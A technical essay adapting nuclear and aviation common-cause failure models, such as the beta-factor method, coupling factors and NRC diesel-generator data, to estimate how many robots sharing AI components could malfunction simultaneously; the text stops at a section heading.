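# Common-cause failure models for estimating how many robots could misbehave at once

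## Shared causes of failure and why they matter for robot fleets

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components within a short time because of one shared cause. Three pumps might stop together because one technician set all three incorrectly, or because all three left the factory with the same weak part. Nuclear engineers have worried about this for decades because a shared cause can disable a reactor's backup equipment along with the equipment it backs up. They built mathematical models to estimate how often that happens. Robots from different makers can run on the same AI components, so a fault in one component could make many robots misbehave at once. An analyst can start from the tools of nuclear risk assessment to estimate how many would misbehave and how often, though engineers developed those tools for a somewhat different question.

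### Basic terms of reliability and risk assessment

Engineers use two measures of how likely a component is to fail. A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of running time, such as one failure per 10,000 hours for a motor. A failure probability is the chance of failure on one occasion or over a stated period. If the rate λ is constant, the probability of failure within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The motor therefore has about a 1% chance of failing in 100 hours of running.

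An emergency diesel generator supplies a nuclear plant with electricity when the outside grid goes down. It stands idle most of the year, so an analyst needs the probability that it fails to start when needed, as well as the rate at which it breaks down once it is running.

Redundancy means installing more components than the job requires, so that the job still gets done when some fail. If one generator can carry the emergency load, a plant with two can lose either one and still carry that load.

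To work out how much protection redundancy provides, analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event (say, no emergency power) and works backwards to the component failures that could produce it. H. A. Watson developed the technique at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The events in a fault tree are connected mainly by two kinds of gate. At an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough to produce the event above it, and the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. At an AND gate, all the inputs have to occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Fault trees are part of probabilistic risk assessment, in which the analyst lists the ways a system can fail and calculates how likely each one is. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began using this kind of assessment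 in 1975.

### Three channels and one in a billion

The multiplication at the AND gate is where the trouble starts. Take a reactor with three identical safety channels, any one of which can shut it down, and suppose that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one channel says nothing about the state of the other two, all three should fail together with probability

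0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or once in a billion demands. A fourth channel would make it once in a trillion.

These figures are not credible. The general rule for three events is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and the calculation above uses 0.001 for all three factors. But after channel A fails, an engineer has good reason to suspect channel B, because it has the same design, the same people calibrate it using the same procedure, and it may well be in the same room.

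Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference presentation, puts common-cause failures at typically a tenth of all failures. Suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from causes that take out every channel (engineers call this share the beta factor). The chance of losing them all then looks like this:

| Identical channels | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of each channel's failures hit every channel |
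|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 10,000 |

With three channels, the system's failure probability is 100,000 times higher than under the independence calculation. The second channel reduces it by a factor of ten, but the third and fourth reduce it very little. Given one failure, the chance of a second is now about 10%, and given two, the chance of a third is over 99%, because two failures together almost always result from the shared cause. Jones concludes more generally that redundancy cannot push the failure probability below that of the common cause, and that when common causes matter and individual failures are fairly rare, going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.

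A tenth is a rule of thumb, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. If only 1% of each channel's failures came from shared causes, all three channels would still fail together about once in 100,000 demands, which is 10,000 times worse than one in a billion. Adding the shared cause as a separate event, joined by an OR gate to the case in which all three channels fail separately, corrects the fault tree. Estimating a defensible probability for that event is much harder than drawing it.

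### Cracked crankshafts and other cases

On August 12, 1983, a crankshaft broke in one of the three emergency diesel generators at the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York, during a test that overloaded the engine. Similar cracks were found in a second generator on August 22 and in the third a day later, according to the NRC's *Issue 91*. All three engines were the same Transamerica Delaval model. Shoreham nominally had three sources of emergency power, but all three had shared the same flaw for some time before the test.

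Strictly speaking, only one of the three generators failed, but the NRC's counting rules include degraded components as well as failed ones. On that basis, the NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights*, a 2003 review of emergency diesel generators, identified 138 common-cause events at U.S. plants from 1980 to 2000. In 22 of them, every generator in the group failed completely. That is about one a year across the 109 reactor units in the data, most of which had only a few generators.

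The causes were mundane. At one site, staff replaced the oil-pressure sensors on all the generators at both reactor units with a modified version, and within five days all of those generators had failures because the new sensors drifted out of calibration. At another, fresh paint stuck the pivots of the linkage that meters fuel to the engine, and the painters had painted both generators at the same time. The link between failures, known as the coupling factor, was a common design in 66 of the 138 events and common maintenance in another 39. Mistakes by plant or contractor staff caused 9 of the 22 total losses, more than any other kind of cause.

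NRC also found that each of the 138 events was essentially unique, which makes it hard to predict common-cause failures by listing them in advance. Twenty-one years of records can support an estimate of how often such failures will happen, but they are much less useful for predicting what the failures will be.

Common-cause failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy, and the term still has no standard definition, according to a *Technical Note* in the journal *Nuclear Safety*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines them as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes", but limits the common-cause term in a risk model to dependencies that the analyst has not already modeled explicitly. If three pumps run off one power supply, for example, the analyst includes the power supply in the fault tree as a separate item. The common-cause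 term covers the remaining dependencies, which come from design flaws and bad procedures that nobody knew to include.

### What robots from different makers can have in common

Two robots with different brand names, bodies and owners may share any of the following:

- A robot foundation model, which is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that robot makers adapt to control their machines. If the original model responds badly to some situation, the adapted versions may inherit the response.
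- A vision component, such as a ready-made network that turns camera images into a list of objects and positions. If it cannot see a certain kind of obstacle, neither can any robot that depends on it.
- A cloud service that handles speech, maps or planning for robots over a network. An outage or a wrong answer reaches every connected machine within moments.
- An update channel, the route by which new software gets to machines already in use. One bad release, or one intruder with access to the channel, can alter thousands of robots in a night.
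- Training data. Two companies that train their models separately can still teach them the same mistake from the same data set, and no parts list will show the connection.

The cloud service is like the power supply that feeds three pumps, because an analyst who knows about it can draw it in a diagram. The inherited defect in a model or data set is more like the Shoreham crankshafts, because it can sit unnoticed in every machine until something triggers misbehaviour.

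Nuclear plants have had a hardware version of this problem. In 1990, eleven operating U.S. plants had Delaval diesels, all of which used sensors from another supplier, Calcon, to shut the engine down when a temperature or pressure went out of range. After malfunctioning Calcon sensors stopped an emergency generator at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, NRC's *Loss of Vital AC Power and the Residual Heat Removal System* (1990) examined whether other plants had had similar problems. An industry database held 32 reports of sensor problems since 1984, two of them doubtful, from five of the eleven plants. One of the five, Catawba, had traced a series of failures to a design flaw and installed redesigned sensors. In August 1988, some of the redesigned sensors at both of Catawba's units turned out to have the wrong trip settings.

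The other six plants may have been luckier, or they may have kept less complete records. Only six of the eleven plants had registered the sensors in the database as separate components. At the remaining five, a sensor failure would be recorded only if it disabled the whole generator. This gap could be wider for robots, because a buyer may know who built the machine but not who supplied its vision network.

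Products from the same supplier may not all share a defect. In *Information Notice No. 83-58* (1983), the NRC warned other owners of Delaval diesels about the Shoreham crankshaft and noted that the engines differed from site to site. Those at River Bend and Rancho Seco had eight cylinders in line, like Shoreham's, but their crankpins were 12 inches across instead of 11. Most of the other sites had V-shaped engines with up to 20 cylinders. The NRC could not yet say how far the problem extended. An analyst faces the same uncertainty when five robot makers have each adapted the same foundation model differently.

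### From redundant parts to whole fleets

A reactor analyst asks whether all of a few redundant parts will fail. If one of two generators fails, nobody is harmed as long as the other one runs. Robots in a fleet are not backups for one another. Each robot that misbehaves can hurt someone or break something by itself, so the fleet analyst has to ask how many of thousands will misbehave together. Adding redundant units to a reactor can only lower the chance of total failure, even if by very little, whereas adding robots that carry a shared component raises the number that one fault can reach.

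A shared cause can make many robots misbehave at once without changing the average number that misbehave each day. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day, so that on average ten do. If they misbehave independently, the daily number stays close to ten, and a day with more than 30 should occur roughly once in 35,000 years. If instead a tenth of each robot's chance comes from a shared cause that makes all 10,000 misbehave at once, the average is still ten a day, but the whole fleet misbehaves on the same day about once in 27 years. Someone who watched only the average would see no difference between the two fleets until such a day occurred.

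The example's two assumptions, the one-tenth figure and a shared cause that affects every unit, come from small groups of hardware, and the true values for robots could be very different. Reactor data can't establish those values. The manufacturer figures in the diesel review cover a total of 236 generators across the whole country, and most European plants have two or four. Reactor models do allow for partial losses (the alpha-factor method tracks how many components each event involves), but only within groups of about that size.

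The records also rarely extend beyond a single plant. In NRC practice, a common-cause group usually contains only redundant components within one system, because the data are reported that way. Some groups include generators from neighbouring units that can supply each other. Pooling data across countries adds events, and the international database that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA) describes holds 224 diesel-generator events from 1977 to 2012. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) note that the same project has published a separate study of failures that involved several reactor units. That study is closer to what a fleet analyst needs, but it still doesn't approach the scale of thousands of machines under many owners.

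Plant staff test idle generators on a schedule, and tests uncovered 65% of the common-cause events in the NRC's review. Only 9% were found when a plant needed the power. A robot fleet is in use every day, so unless its makers test for shared defects beforehand, the first sign of one is likely to be misbehaviour.

To estimate how many robots in a fleet could misbehave at once, the analyst first defines which behaviour counts, which robots are included, and what span of time counts as "at once". The analyst then lists the shared causes and estimates how often each produces a shock, an event that strikes the whole group and causes some or all of it to fail. For each shock, the analyst counts the exposed robots, which are those that carry the shared component and are active at that moment, and estimates the affected fraction, the share of exposed robots that misbehave. Where vendors use different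 models, the analyst also has to estimate how often those models fail in the same situation. Together, these figures give the exceedance frequency, the expected number of times per year that more than a given number of robots misbehave at once.

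## Defining the event, the group of robots and the time window

The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst defines misbehaviour, the group of robots and "at once". If 10,000 robots each make a one-minute error every 1,000 hours, on average fewer than one is in error at any moment, but about 240 make an error on any day.

### Harmful motion and safe stops

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airliner manufacturers, defines a failure as anything that leaves a part no longer functioning as intended, including both loss of function and malfunction. By that definition, a warehouse robot that halts in an aisle has failed, and so has one that drives into a worker. Both belong in the analysis, but a combined total would be of little use because a thousand halted robots and a thousand robots moving dangerously call for very different responses.

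Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024), in *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace*, use a computer model of a flight control system in which each component is working, lost or erroneous. They consider it reasonable to assume that no internal shared cause will produce a loss in one component and an erroneous output in another.

That assumption is less reliable for robots from different makers. Suppose two makers use the same vision network, which fails to detect glass doors. One maker has added a laser scanner that detects the door and stops the robot, while the other maker's robot drives into the glass. The same defect causes a safe stop in one product and harmful motion in the other, so the analyst needs two affected fractions for each shared cause, one for stops and one for harmful motion.

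A safe stop can still cause harm. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider failures in combination, because several conditions that are minor or major separately can add up to a hazardous or catastrophic one. One delivery robot stopped on a street crossing is a nuisance, but 500 stopped on crossings at the same time could hold up ambulances.

"Functioning as intended" is also an awkward test for a trained model. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation and may cause failures. A foundation model that never learned about glass doors has an error of this kind, but an analyst who looks only for broken parts will count zero failures. It is safer to define misbehaviour by what the robot does, for example any contact with a person above a stated force, or any movement outside the permitted area. Staff can then check the robot's logs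 for misbehaviour without knowing the cause.

### Coupling factors and common-cause groups

The cause of a failure explains why one component failed, and the coupling factor explains why others failed with it. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide to modeling common-cause failures, sorts coupling factors into three classes, which carry over to robots fairly well:

- Hardware-based factors concern what the components are: their design, internal parts, manufacture and installation. For robots, this class has to include the foundation model, the vision network and the training data as well as motors and batteries.
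- Operation-based factors concern what people do with the components. The same staff may run them, follow the same procedures or service them on the same schedule. Robots can also share an update schedule, default settings or a team of remote operators.
- Environment-based factors include the location and whatever passes through the component, such as the fluid in a pump. The nearest equivalent for a robot is the data it takes in, such as a shared map. Weather, lighting and the local radio network belong here too.

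A common-cause group, in the definition that the NRC uses, is a set of components, usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, with a high potential to fail from the same cause. To find the groups in a mixed fleet, the analyst can list the robots against what they share. Here is an invented example with five makers and 10,000 active robots:

| Maker | Active robots | Foundation model | Vision network | Cloud service | Workplace |
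|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | M1 | V1 | C1 | Warehouses |
| B | 2,500 | M1 | V2 | C1 | Warehouses |
| C | 2,000 | M1 | V1 | None | Hospitals |
| D | 1,000 | M2 | V1 | C2 | Warehouses |
| E | 500 | M2 | V2 | C1 | Hospitals |

Each column groups the robots differently. Model M1 is in 8,500 robots, vision network V1 is in 7,000, cloud service C1 serves 7,000 (not the same 7,000), and 7,500 robots work in warehouses. A defect that appears only when M1 and V1 run together could affect the 6,000 robots from makers A and C.

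Grouping the robots by brand gives a largest group of 4,000, less than half the number that carry M1. Treating the whole fleet as one group gives 10,000, although no component in the table is in every robot. Adding up the three largest component groups gives 22,500, more than twice the size of the fleet, because maker A's robots are counted three times.

Double counting of this sort also distorts probabilities. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) considers three components that follow the same procedures, two of which also share a location. If an analyst puts all three in one group and the two that share a location in another, a conventional model can give two different probabilities for the joint failure of the same pair. Using only the largest reasonable group, as other analysts have suggested, ignores the shared location. Shorthill and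 colleagues instead give each coupling factor its own group and assume that when a group fails, every member fails. They then use a scoring checklist to get a beta factor for each group. Their approach suits the robot table because a defect in M1 and an outage of C1 are separate events with separate frequencies, even though both affect maker A.

A group can also be wider than the one its data came from. Some plant models apply the NRC's single-unit figures to generators in neighbouring units. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a concern that this overstates the risk, because coupling between units is probably weaker than coupling within one. Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the NRC's database, plans to search the records site by site for emergency generators and for service-water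 pumps and strainers. An analyst who measures how often maker A's robots fail together and applies the figure to all five makers has the same problem.

The table also goes out of date. If maker B installs a new version of M1 on half of its 2,500 robots, they will form two groups, and some defects will be in only one version. Each row therefore needs a software version and a date.

### The aircraft method for checking independence

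Aircraft manufacturers use common mode analysis to check claims that a flight control system is safe because its backups won't fail together. The main industry description of the method is in SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), also known as ARP4761A, which revised guidelines from 1996. The FAA's circular, AC 25.1309-1B, dates from August 2024 and replaced a 1988 version.

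The FAA uses three studies to check whether failures are independent. Zonal safety analysis covers equipment installed close together in the same part of the aircraft. Particular risk analysis covers events from outside the system, such as a bird strike, a burst tire or a fire. Common mode analysis tests whether failures that engineers assumed to be independent really are, given possible mistakes in specification, design, installation, maintenance and manufacture.

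Lanzani and colleagues show how an engineer can do the last of these systematically. The engineer first lists the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident, then takes every pair of failures in each set and looks for anything that could cause both. If two failures are enough to cause the accident, a shared cause would be a single point of failure, and the designers have to deal with it. If the accident needs three failures, they only suggest a remedy, and if it needs four or more, they don't consider a link between two of them immediately dangerous. This ranking works as long as the shared cause produces only two of the failures, but one that produced all four would still cause the accident.

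The method is mainly a qualitative check of claimed independence. It does not estimate how often a shared cause will occur or how many components it will affect. Lanzani and colleagues note that the industry doesn't attach probabilities to common modes because finding realistic probabilities is impractical. In the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, experts from the Brazilian, European, U.S. and Canadian aviation authorities also describe the industry's techniques as qualitative. They found that this has made it hard for the authorities to agree on what counts as enough protection. The group met for more than three years, until April 2025, to work out a common approach.

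Aircraft certification can do without such probabilities. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Certification therefore only has to establish whether a dangerous common cause exists. A fleet analyst who wants to know how many robots will misbehave, and how often, needs figures from another source.

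Robots are not backups for one another, so there are no cut sets to search, but requiring evidence of independence is still worthwhile. The analyst can write down each claim of independence and try to disprove it. One such claim is that robots from makers B and D will not misbehave for the same reason. The table lists different foundation models, vision networks and cloud services for them. However, both work in warehouses, so a new kind of floor marking could confuse both. They may also have learned from the same training data, which the table doesn't list. Until someone has looked into these possibilities, the analyst should treat a shared cause as possible for B and D.

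SAE International notes that its processes may be useful in many applications besides aircraft, but its guidelines do not cover security threats, and they leave the assessment of products already in service to other documents. The FAA's definition of an external event also excludes sabotage. An analyst of a robot fleet therefore has to add bad updates and intrusions to the list of shared causes.

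### Known dependencies and residual causes

The risk model includes known dependencies, such as shared power supplies, separately from residual causes, which nobody can list in advance. The two are easy to confuse in digital systems.

Ma and colleagues distinguish two meanings of common-cause failure in digital control systems. An internal common-cause failure affects redundant parts of the control system itself, for example when several copies of the same software fail together. In an external one, the control system's failure also disables the equipment it controls, possibly across several plant systems. The external kind falls outside the traditional definition, which covers only redundant components, though people often call it a common-cause failure too. Ma and colleagues say that analysts should include such dependencies explicitly in the risk model instead of using the statistical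 methods developed for hardware.

A cloud service can suffer both internal and external common-cause failures. Suppose that C1 runs on three servers with identical software, any one of which can carry the load. A bug that crashes all three is an internal common-cause failure, and the nuclear models suit it well because engineers built them for identical channels like these. When the service goes down, all 7,000 connected robots lose it, which is an external failure. The makers can check their designs to see how the robots will respond, so the analyst doesn't need a statistical model for that. If A and E built their robots to stop when the connection drops, and B built its robots to carry on with their last instructions, an outage produces 4,500 safe stops and 2,500 robots moving on stale instructions. At this step, the analyst only has to estimate how often C1 goes down.

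A hidden defect in foundation model M1 is different because the analyst knows which robots carry the model but not what the defect is, what will trigger it or how each maker's version will respond. A practical rule is to put an item in the diagram if the analyst can write down beforehand which robots its failure would affect and what they would do. Otherwise, the item stays in the residual term, even when the shared component is known.

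Once an item is in the diagram, its events have to be removed from the data used to estimate the residual term. Operating records usually mix these events with the residual ones. The NRC's database has a cause code for failures due to the state of another component. Ma and colleagues give the example of a diesel generator with no fuel in its storage tanks. Suppose a robot operator logs ten incidents in five years in which many robots failed together, and six were cloud outages. If the outages are already in the diagram, the residual rate is four events in five years, or 0.8 a year. Using all ten would give 2 a year and count every outage twice.

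### Latent defects and triggers

Most residual causes require two events to produce a failure. NUREG/CR-5485 distinguishes a conditioning event, which makes a component more likely to fail, from a trigger event, which causes the failure. If a technician leaves the seal off an electrical cabinet, the cabinet keeps working until steam fills the room. The missing seal is the conditioning event and the steam is the trigger. If the technician leaves the seals off three cabinets, a steam leak disables all three if they are in the same room, but only one if they are in separate rooms.

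Software fails in much the same way. Shorthill and colleagues describe a software failure as a hidden defect that certain operating conditions trigger. Several components fail together when they share the defect and the trigger reaches them all. A developer can create a shared defect by making the same mistake in every controller. A maintenance procedure that shuts down half of the system limits the trigger to the half still running.

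In the Certification Management Team's account, a development error sits in the certified design and does nothing until a particular combination of inputs, operating state, surroundings or crew actions turns it into a fault. The designers probably did not anticipate that combination, so their testing did not cover it. The fault may stay within one component, become a failure that a monitor catches, or affect the whole aircraft. In a robot, the vision network might misread a wet floor as a drop. The route planner might choose a safe path anyway, a speed limiter might stop the robot, or the robot might swerve into someone. So even when every robot is exposed to the trigger, far fewer may misbehave.

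The analyst can estimate how often a shock occurs by multiplying the chance that the defect is present by the frequency of the trigger. The FAA uses the same arithmetic for hidden hardware failures. If one part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and a second part fails once in a million flight hours, the two coincide about once in a billion flight hours.

For a fleet, however, "1 in 1,000" can mean two things. It can be the chance that an individual robot has a worn sensor, in which case about ten of 10,000 robots have one at any time, and a trigger that reaches the whole fleet affects those ten. If it is instead the chance that the shared model contains a certain design defect, the same trigger affects either no robots or all 10,000, although the average is still ten.

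### Local triggers, global triggers and the time window

Suppose that all 10,000 robots are active and carry the same defect, which makes a robot misbehave for one minute whenever it sees a certain reflection. Each robot meets such a reflection once per 1,000 hours, independently of the others. The fleet then has 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 cases an hour. Each lasts one-sixtieth of an hour, so the average number of robots misbehaving at any moment is

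10 × 1/60 ≈ 0.17.

Five or more robots would misbehave together between two and three times a year, for about 12 seconds each time. Ten or more would do so about once in 50 million years. A large simultaneous failure is practically impossible even though every robot shares the defect, because the trigger is local.

If every robot installs a faulty update at the same moment, or the software cannot handle a particular date, all 10,000 can misbehave in the same minute. If this happened once in ten years, it would raise the average number misbehaving at any moment by only 0.002.

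A global trigger, such as a date, is also harder to find in advance. The reflection causes about 240 cases on the first day, so somebody will notice it, while the date causes none until it arrives. A tester who runs one robot for 1,000 hours in realistic conditions has a 63% chance of encountering the reflection at least once, but will not find the date problem without setting the clock forward.

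Many triggers fall in between. Suppose the reflection comes from low sun through a skylight, and the fleet works in 50 buildings with 200 robots in each. Each robot still meets the trigger once per 1,000 hours, but all 200 in a building meet it together. The average remains 0.17, but 200 robots misbehave at the same moment every 20 hours. The analyst cannot distinguish this case from the independent one using only the failure rate per robot, and needs the time and place of each incident.

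The choice of window can hide the difference between local and global triggers. This is what the analyst would count for the independent reflections and for a trigger that reaches every robot at once:

| Meaning of "at once" | Average count, independent reflections | Count when one trigger reaches all |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment | 0.17 | 10,000 |
| Within the same hour | 10 | 10,000 |
| Within the same day | about 240 | 10,000 |
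| Within the same 30 days | about 5,100 | 10,000 |

A 30-day window makes unrelated incidents look like half a fleet failing together. An analyst could choose such a long window by confusing it with what the FAA calls exposure time, the period between when an item is known to be working properly and when it will next be known to be. For a software defect, that period might run from the release to a verified fix a month later. At Shoreham, inspectors found three cracked crankshafts over eleven days, but it was reasonable to treat them as one event because each crack put its generator in doubt the whole time. A robot with a hidden defect, however, works normally until something triggers the defect, so the analyst should count how many robots misbehave at the same time rather than how many have the defect.

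A window can also be too short. If the faulty update reaches the 10,000 robots evenly over ten hours, and each one misbehaves for a minute after installing it, only about 17 are misbehaving at any moment, though all of them will have done so by the end of the day. If each incident needs an hour of human attention, about 1,000 robots need attention at a time. An analyst should use the figure of 17 to estimate the danger to a pedestrian from moving robots at a given moment, and the figure of 1,000 to decide how many people the operator needs on call. An analyst planning for both should calculate both figures and state the window next to each.

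## The beta-factor method

Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor method in 1975. It is one of the oldest models of common-cause failure and the simplest to use, because the analyst needs only two numbers: Q, the probability that a component fails, and the beta factor β, the share of Q due to causes that fail the whole group.

### The formula and a three-channel example

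The method divides Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here (1 − β)Q is the probability that the component fails by itself, and βQ is the probability that a shared cause makes every component in the group fail. An analyst who works with failure rates can replace Q with λ. The model includes no other kind of failure, so in a group of three, a shared cause never makes exactly two components fail.

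Take three safety channels, any one of which can shut down a reactor, with Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05. Each channel fails by itself with probability 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095, and the shared cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The reactor loses all three channels if each one fails separately or if the shared cause occurs:

0.00095³ + 0.00005 ≈ 0.0000000009 + 0.00005 ≈ 0.00005

That is about 5 in 100,000, compared with one in a billion if the channels were independent. The shared cause contributes more than 50,000 times as much as the three separate failures, so βQ makes up nearly all of the total. It still dominates if the reactor needs two working channels out of three. Any of three pairs of channels could then fail separately, which adds 3 × 0.00095², or about 0.000003, and raises the total by only about 5%.

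Separate failures matter more when components are unreliable. In a study of launch vehicles for NASA, Hark, Britton and colleagues plotted the failure probability of a redundant pair against both the independent failure rate and the beta factor. The formula for that probability is ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ. If Q is 0.1 and β is 0.05, separate failures contribute 0.009 and the shared cause contributes 0.005, so better individual components would still help a good deal. As a rough guide, the shared cause causes most failures of a pair when β is much larger than Q.

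### Choosing β from records

With good records, the analyst can estimate β by dividing the number of component failures that occurred in whole-group events by the total number of component failures. Suppose the records of many three-channel systems contain 57 single failures and one event that failed all three channels. Three of the 60 channel failures then came from a shared cause, so β = 3/60 = 0.05. Counting events instead of channels would give 1/58, or 0.017, which underestimates β by a factor of about three.

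The estimate is also sensitive to single events. One more triple failure would raise β to 6/63, or 9.5%, and without the one that occurred, β would be zero. An event that failed two of the three channels doesn't fit the definition. Counting it as a total loss makes β too high, and leaving it out omits a real shared cause from the model.

New systems have no such records, so analysts usually borrow a ratio from other equipment. This practice assumes that an analyst can combine a generic ratio with the failure rate of the particular system, as O’Connor and Mosleh describe in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. But β can change even when the shared cause does not, because it is a ratio. In the three-channel example, suppose that engineers halve the number of separate failures. Q falls from 0.001 to 0.000525, the shared cause still has a probability of 0.00005, and β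 rises from 5% to 9.5%. An analyst who kept the old 5% would report that the shared risk had almost halved when it had not changed. The same problem would arise if a robot maker fitted better motors but left its vision network unchanged.

The chance that a whole group fails together also depends on the group's size. Civil aircraft manufacturers attach no probabilities to common modes, but NASA analysts do, and some use a rule of thumb such as Jones's one-tenth figure. Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, used nuclear data instead because the aerospace industry had too little of its own. He considered a spacecraft with up to eight redundant communication lines, each with a notional 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In the nuclear data, the share that corresponds to failure of the whole group falls from 6.9% in groups of two to 2.5% in groups of four and 0.4% in groups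 of eight. Harden therefore estimated that all eight lines would fail once in about 233,200 missions. Using 6.9% for every group size, as a simple beta-factor calculation does, would have given about once in 14,500 missions, or 16 times as often.

Analysts also have to adjust β when a group spans several reactor units. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, cites a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, in which only about 10% involved similar components in different units. Until better estimates are available, analysts are to multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 for cross-unit failures and test how much the result depends on that figure. A β of 0.05 within a unit would become 0.005 between units. Applying the same discount to software would be risky, because copies of a vision network are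 identical wherever they run, while diesel generators at different units have their own wear and repair histories.

### Screening values and checklists

When there are too few records for an estimate, an analyst can start with a deliberately cautious figure. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide, gives screening values in Table 3-1. They depend on the size of the group, how many components the system needs, and whether staff test the components in turn or all at once. For a pair of components, the value is about 5% if staff test them in turn and about 10% if they test both at once. If the shared failure adds almost nothing to the plant's risk even at the screening value, the analyst can keep that value and work on something else.

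Engineers can use checklists to adjust β to a particular design. Part 6 of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, contains a questionnaire on factors such as the physical separation of channels, differences between their designs, maintenance procedures and staff training. The score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for control logic, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators such as valves. Automatic diagnostic tests improve the score because detecting the first failure quickly may give staff time to act before the second.

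The checklist in IEC 61508 derives from a method that R. A. Humphreys published in 1987. Shorthill and colleagues compare it with another scheme from the same year, by B. D. Johnston, and show how much β can depend on the arithmetic. In Johnston's scheme, the analyst scores each of 19 defences between zero and one, where a low score means a strong defence, and multiplies the scores to get β. If 18 defences are nearly worthless, at 0.99 each, and one is good, at 0.1, β is 0.083, which makes a poorly protected system look reasonably safe. The product also shrinks as the list gets longer, so 19 mediocre scores of 0.8 give a β of only 0.014.

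Humphreys instead calculates β by adding points. The analyst grades eight features of the system from A (poor) to E (ideal), looks up the points for each grade, and divides the total by 51,000. Because the points are added, a good grade for one feature can't cancel bad grades for the other seven. The divisor and the points keep β between 0.001 and 0.3, a range that Humphreys chose to match the values in the literature of the time.

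### Scoring software

An upper limit of 0.3 is hard to defend for software. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, note that common-mode hardware failures are often spread out over time, which has helped reactor systems cope with them. But identical software in identical redundant systems can fail in all of them at once.

Shorthill and colleagues therefore changed the additive scheme. They raised the upper limit to 0.999 and gave the most weight to the diversity of the software and the similarity of its inputs. Input similarity replaced physical separation because moving a computer to another room affects its software only if the move also changes the conditions in which the software runs.

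They tried the scheme on a digital system that shuts down a reactor. It has four divisions, each with its own sensors and two processors that decide whether the sensor readings call for a shutdown. All eight processors run the same software. These are the points for the group of eight, with the grades in brackets and the five features that matter least for the software combined:

| Feature | Hardware | Software |
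|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1,800 (A) | 7,992 (A) |
| Redundancy and diversity | 212 (B+) | 23,976 (A) |
| Separation (hardware) or input similarity (software) | 8 (E) | 10,112 (A+) |
| Tests, control, safety culture, analysis and human-machine interface | 297 | 838 |
| Total points | 2,317 | 42,918 |
| Divide by | 51,000 | 100,000 |
| β | 0.045 | 0.429 |

The two processors in each division also form a group, because they share sensors, and the software β for that group is 0.568. The two software β values add up to 0.997. So when the software in one processor fails, there is a 43% chance that all eight processors have failed from the same cause, a 57% chance that only the two in that division have, and a 0.3% chance that the processor has failed alone.

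No observed failures went into these figures, although they look precise. The hardware β depends mainly on the grade for "understanding", which supplies 1,800 of the 2,317 points. A grade of C instead of A would reduce β from 0.045 to 0.012. Shorthill and colleagues remark that their results match the expectation that identical software will mostly fail together, but this agreement is weak evidence because they raised the upper limit and chose the weights with that expectation in mind. The scheme is more useful for comparing two designs, or for making an analyst explain each grade, than for establishing that β is 0.429 rather than 0.2.

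When a robot belongs to several groups, the groups' betas can add up to more than one. If an analyst gave a foundation model, a vision network and a route planner a β of 0.429 each, shared causes would account for 129% of the robot's failures. One remedy is to scale the values down until they add up to one. Each would then be 0.333, and the modelled probability of a robot misbehaving by itself would be zero.

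### Common-cause checks inside a single robot

Robot makers already score their machines for common-cause failure, but only within each machine. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, relies on two general machinery standards for control systems that perform safety functions such as an emergency stop. One is ISO 13849-1 (fourth edition, 2023). Under it, a designer who builds a safety function with two channels earns points for measures such as separating the channels' wiring, using different technologies in each, and protecting them from electrical interference. The design needs at least 65 points out of 100.

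IEC 62061 (second edition, 2021) has a similar checklist but converts the score into a beta factor, ranging from 10% for the weakest designs to 1% for the strongest.

Suppose a maker builds an emergency stop with two channels, each using a processor from a different supplier. If one processor has a flaw, the other can still stop the arm, so the design earns its points for diversity. If the maker then sells 10,000 of these robots, they all contain the same two processors. Each robot still gets the same score, because the questions concern only the two channels in one machine, not how many other robots exist or what they have in common.

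The checklist also covers only the safety function. If the AI model that chooses the robot's path performs no safety function, a designer can earn all 100 points without examining it. A reliable emergency stop reduces the harm when a robot misbehaves, provided a person or sensor activates it, but two robots with perfect scores and the same foundation model can still turn the wrong way at the same time.

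### Applying the method to 10,000 robots

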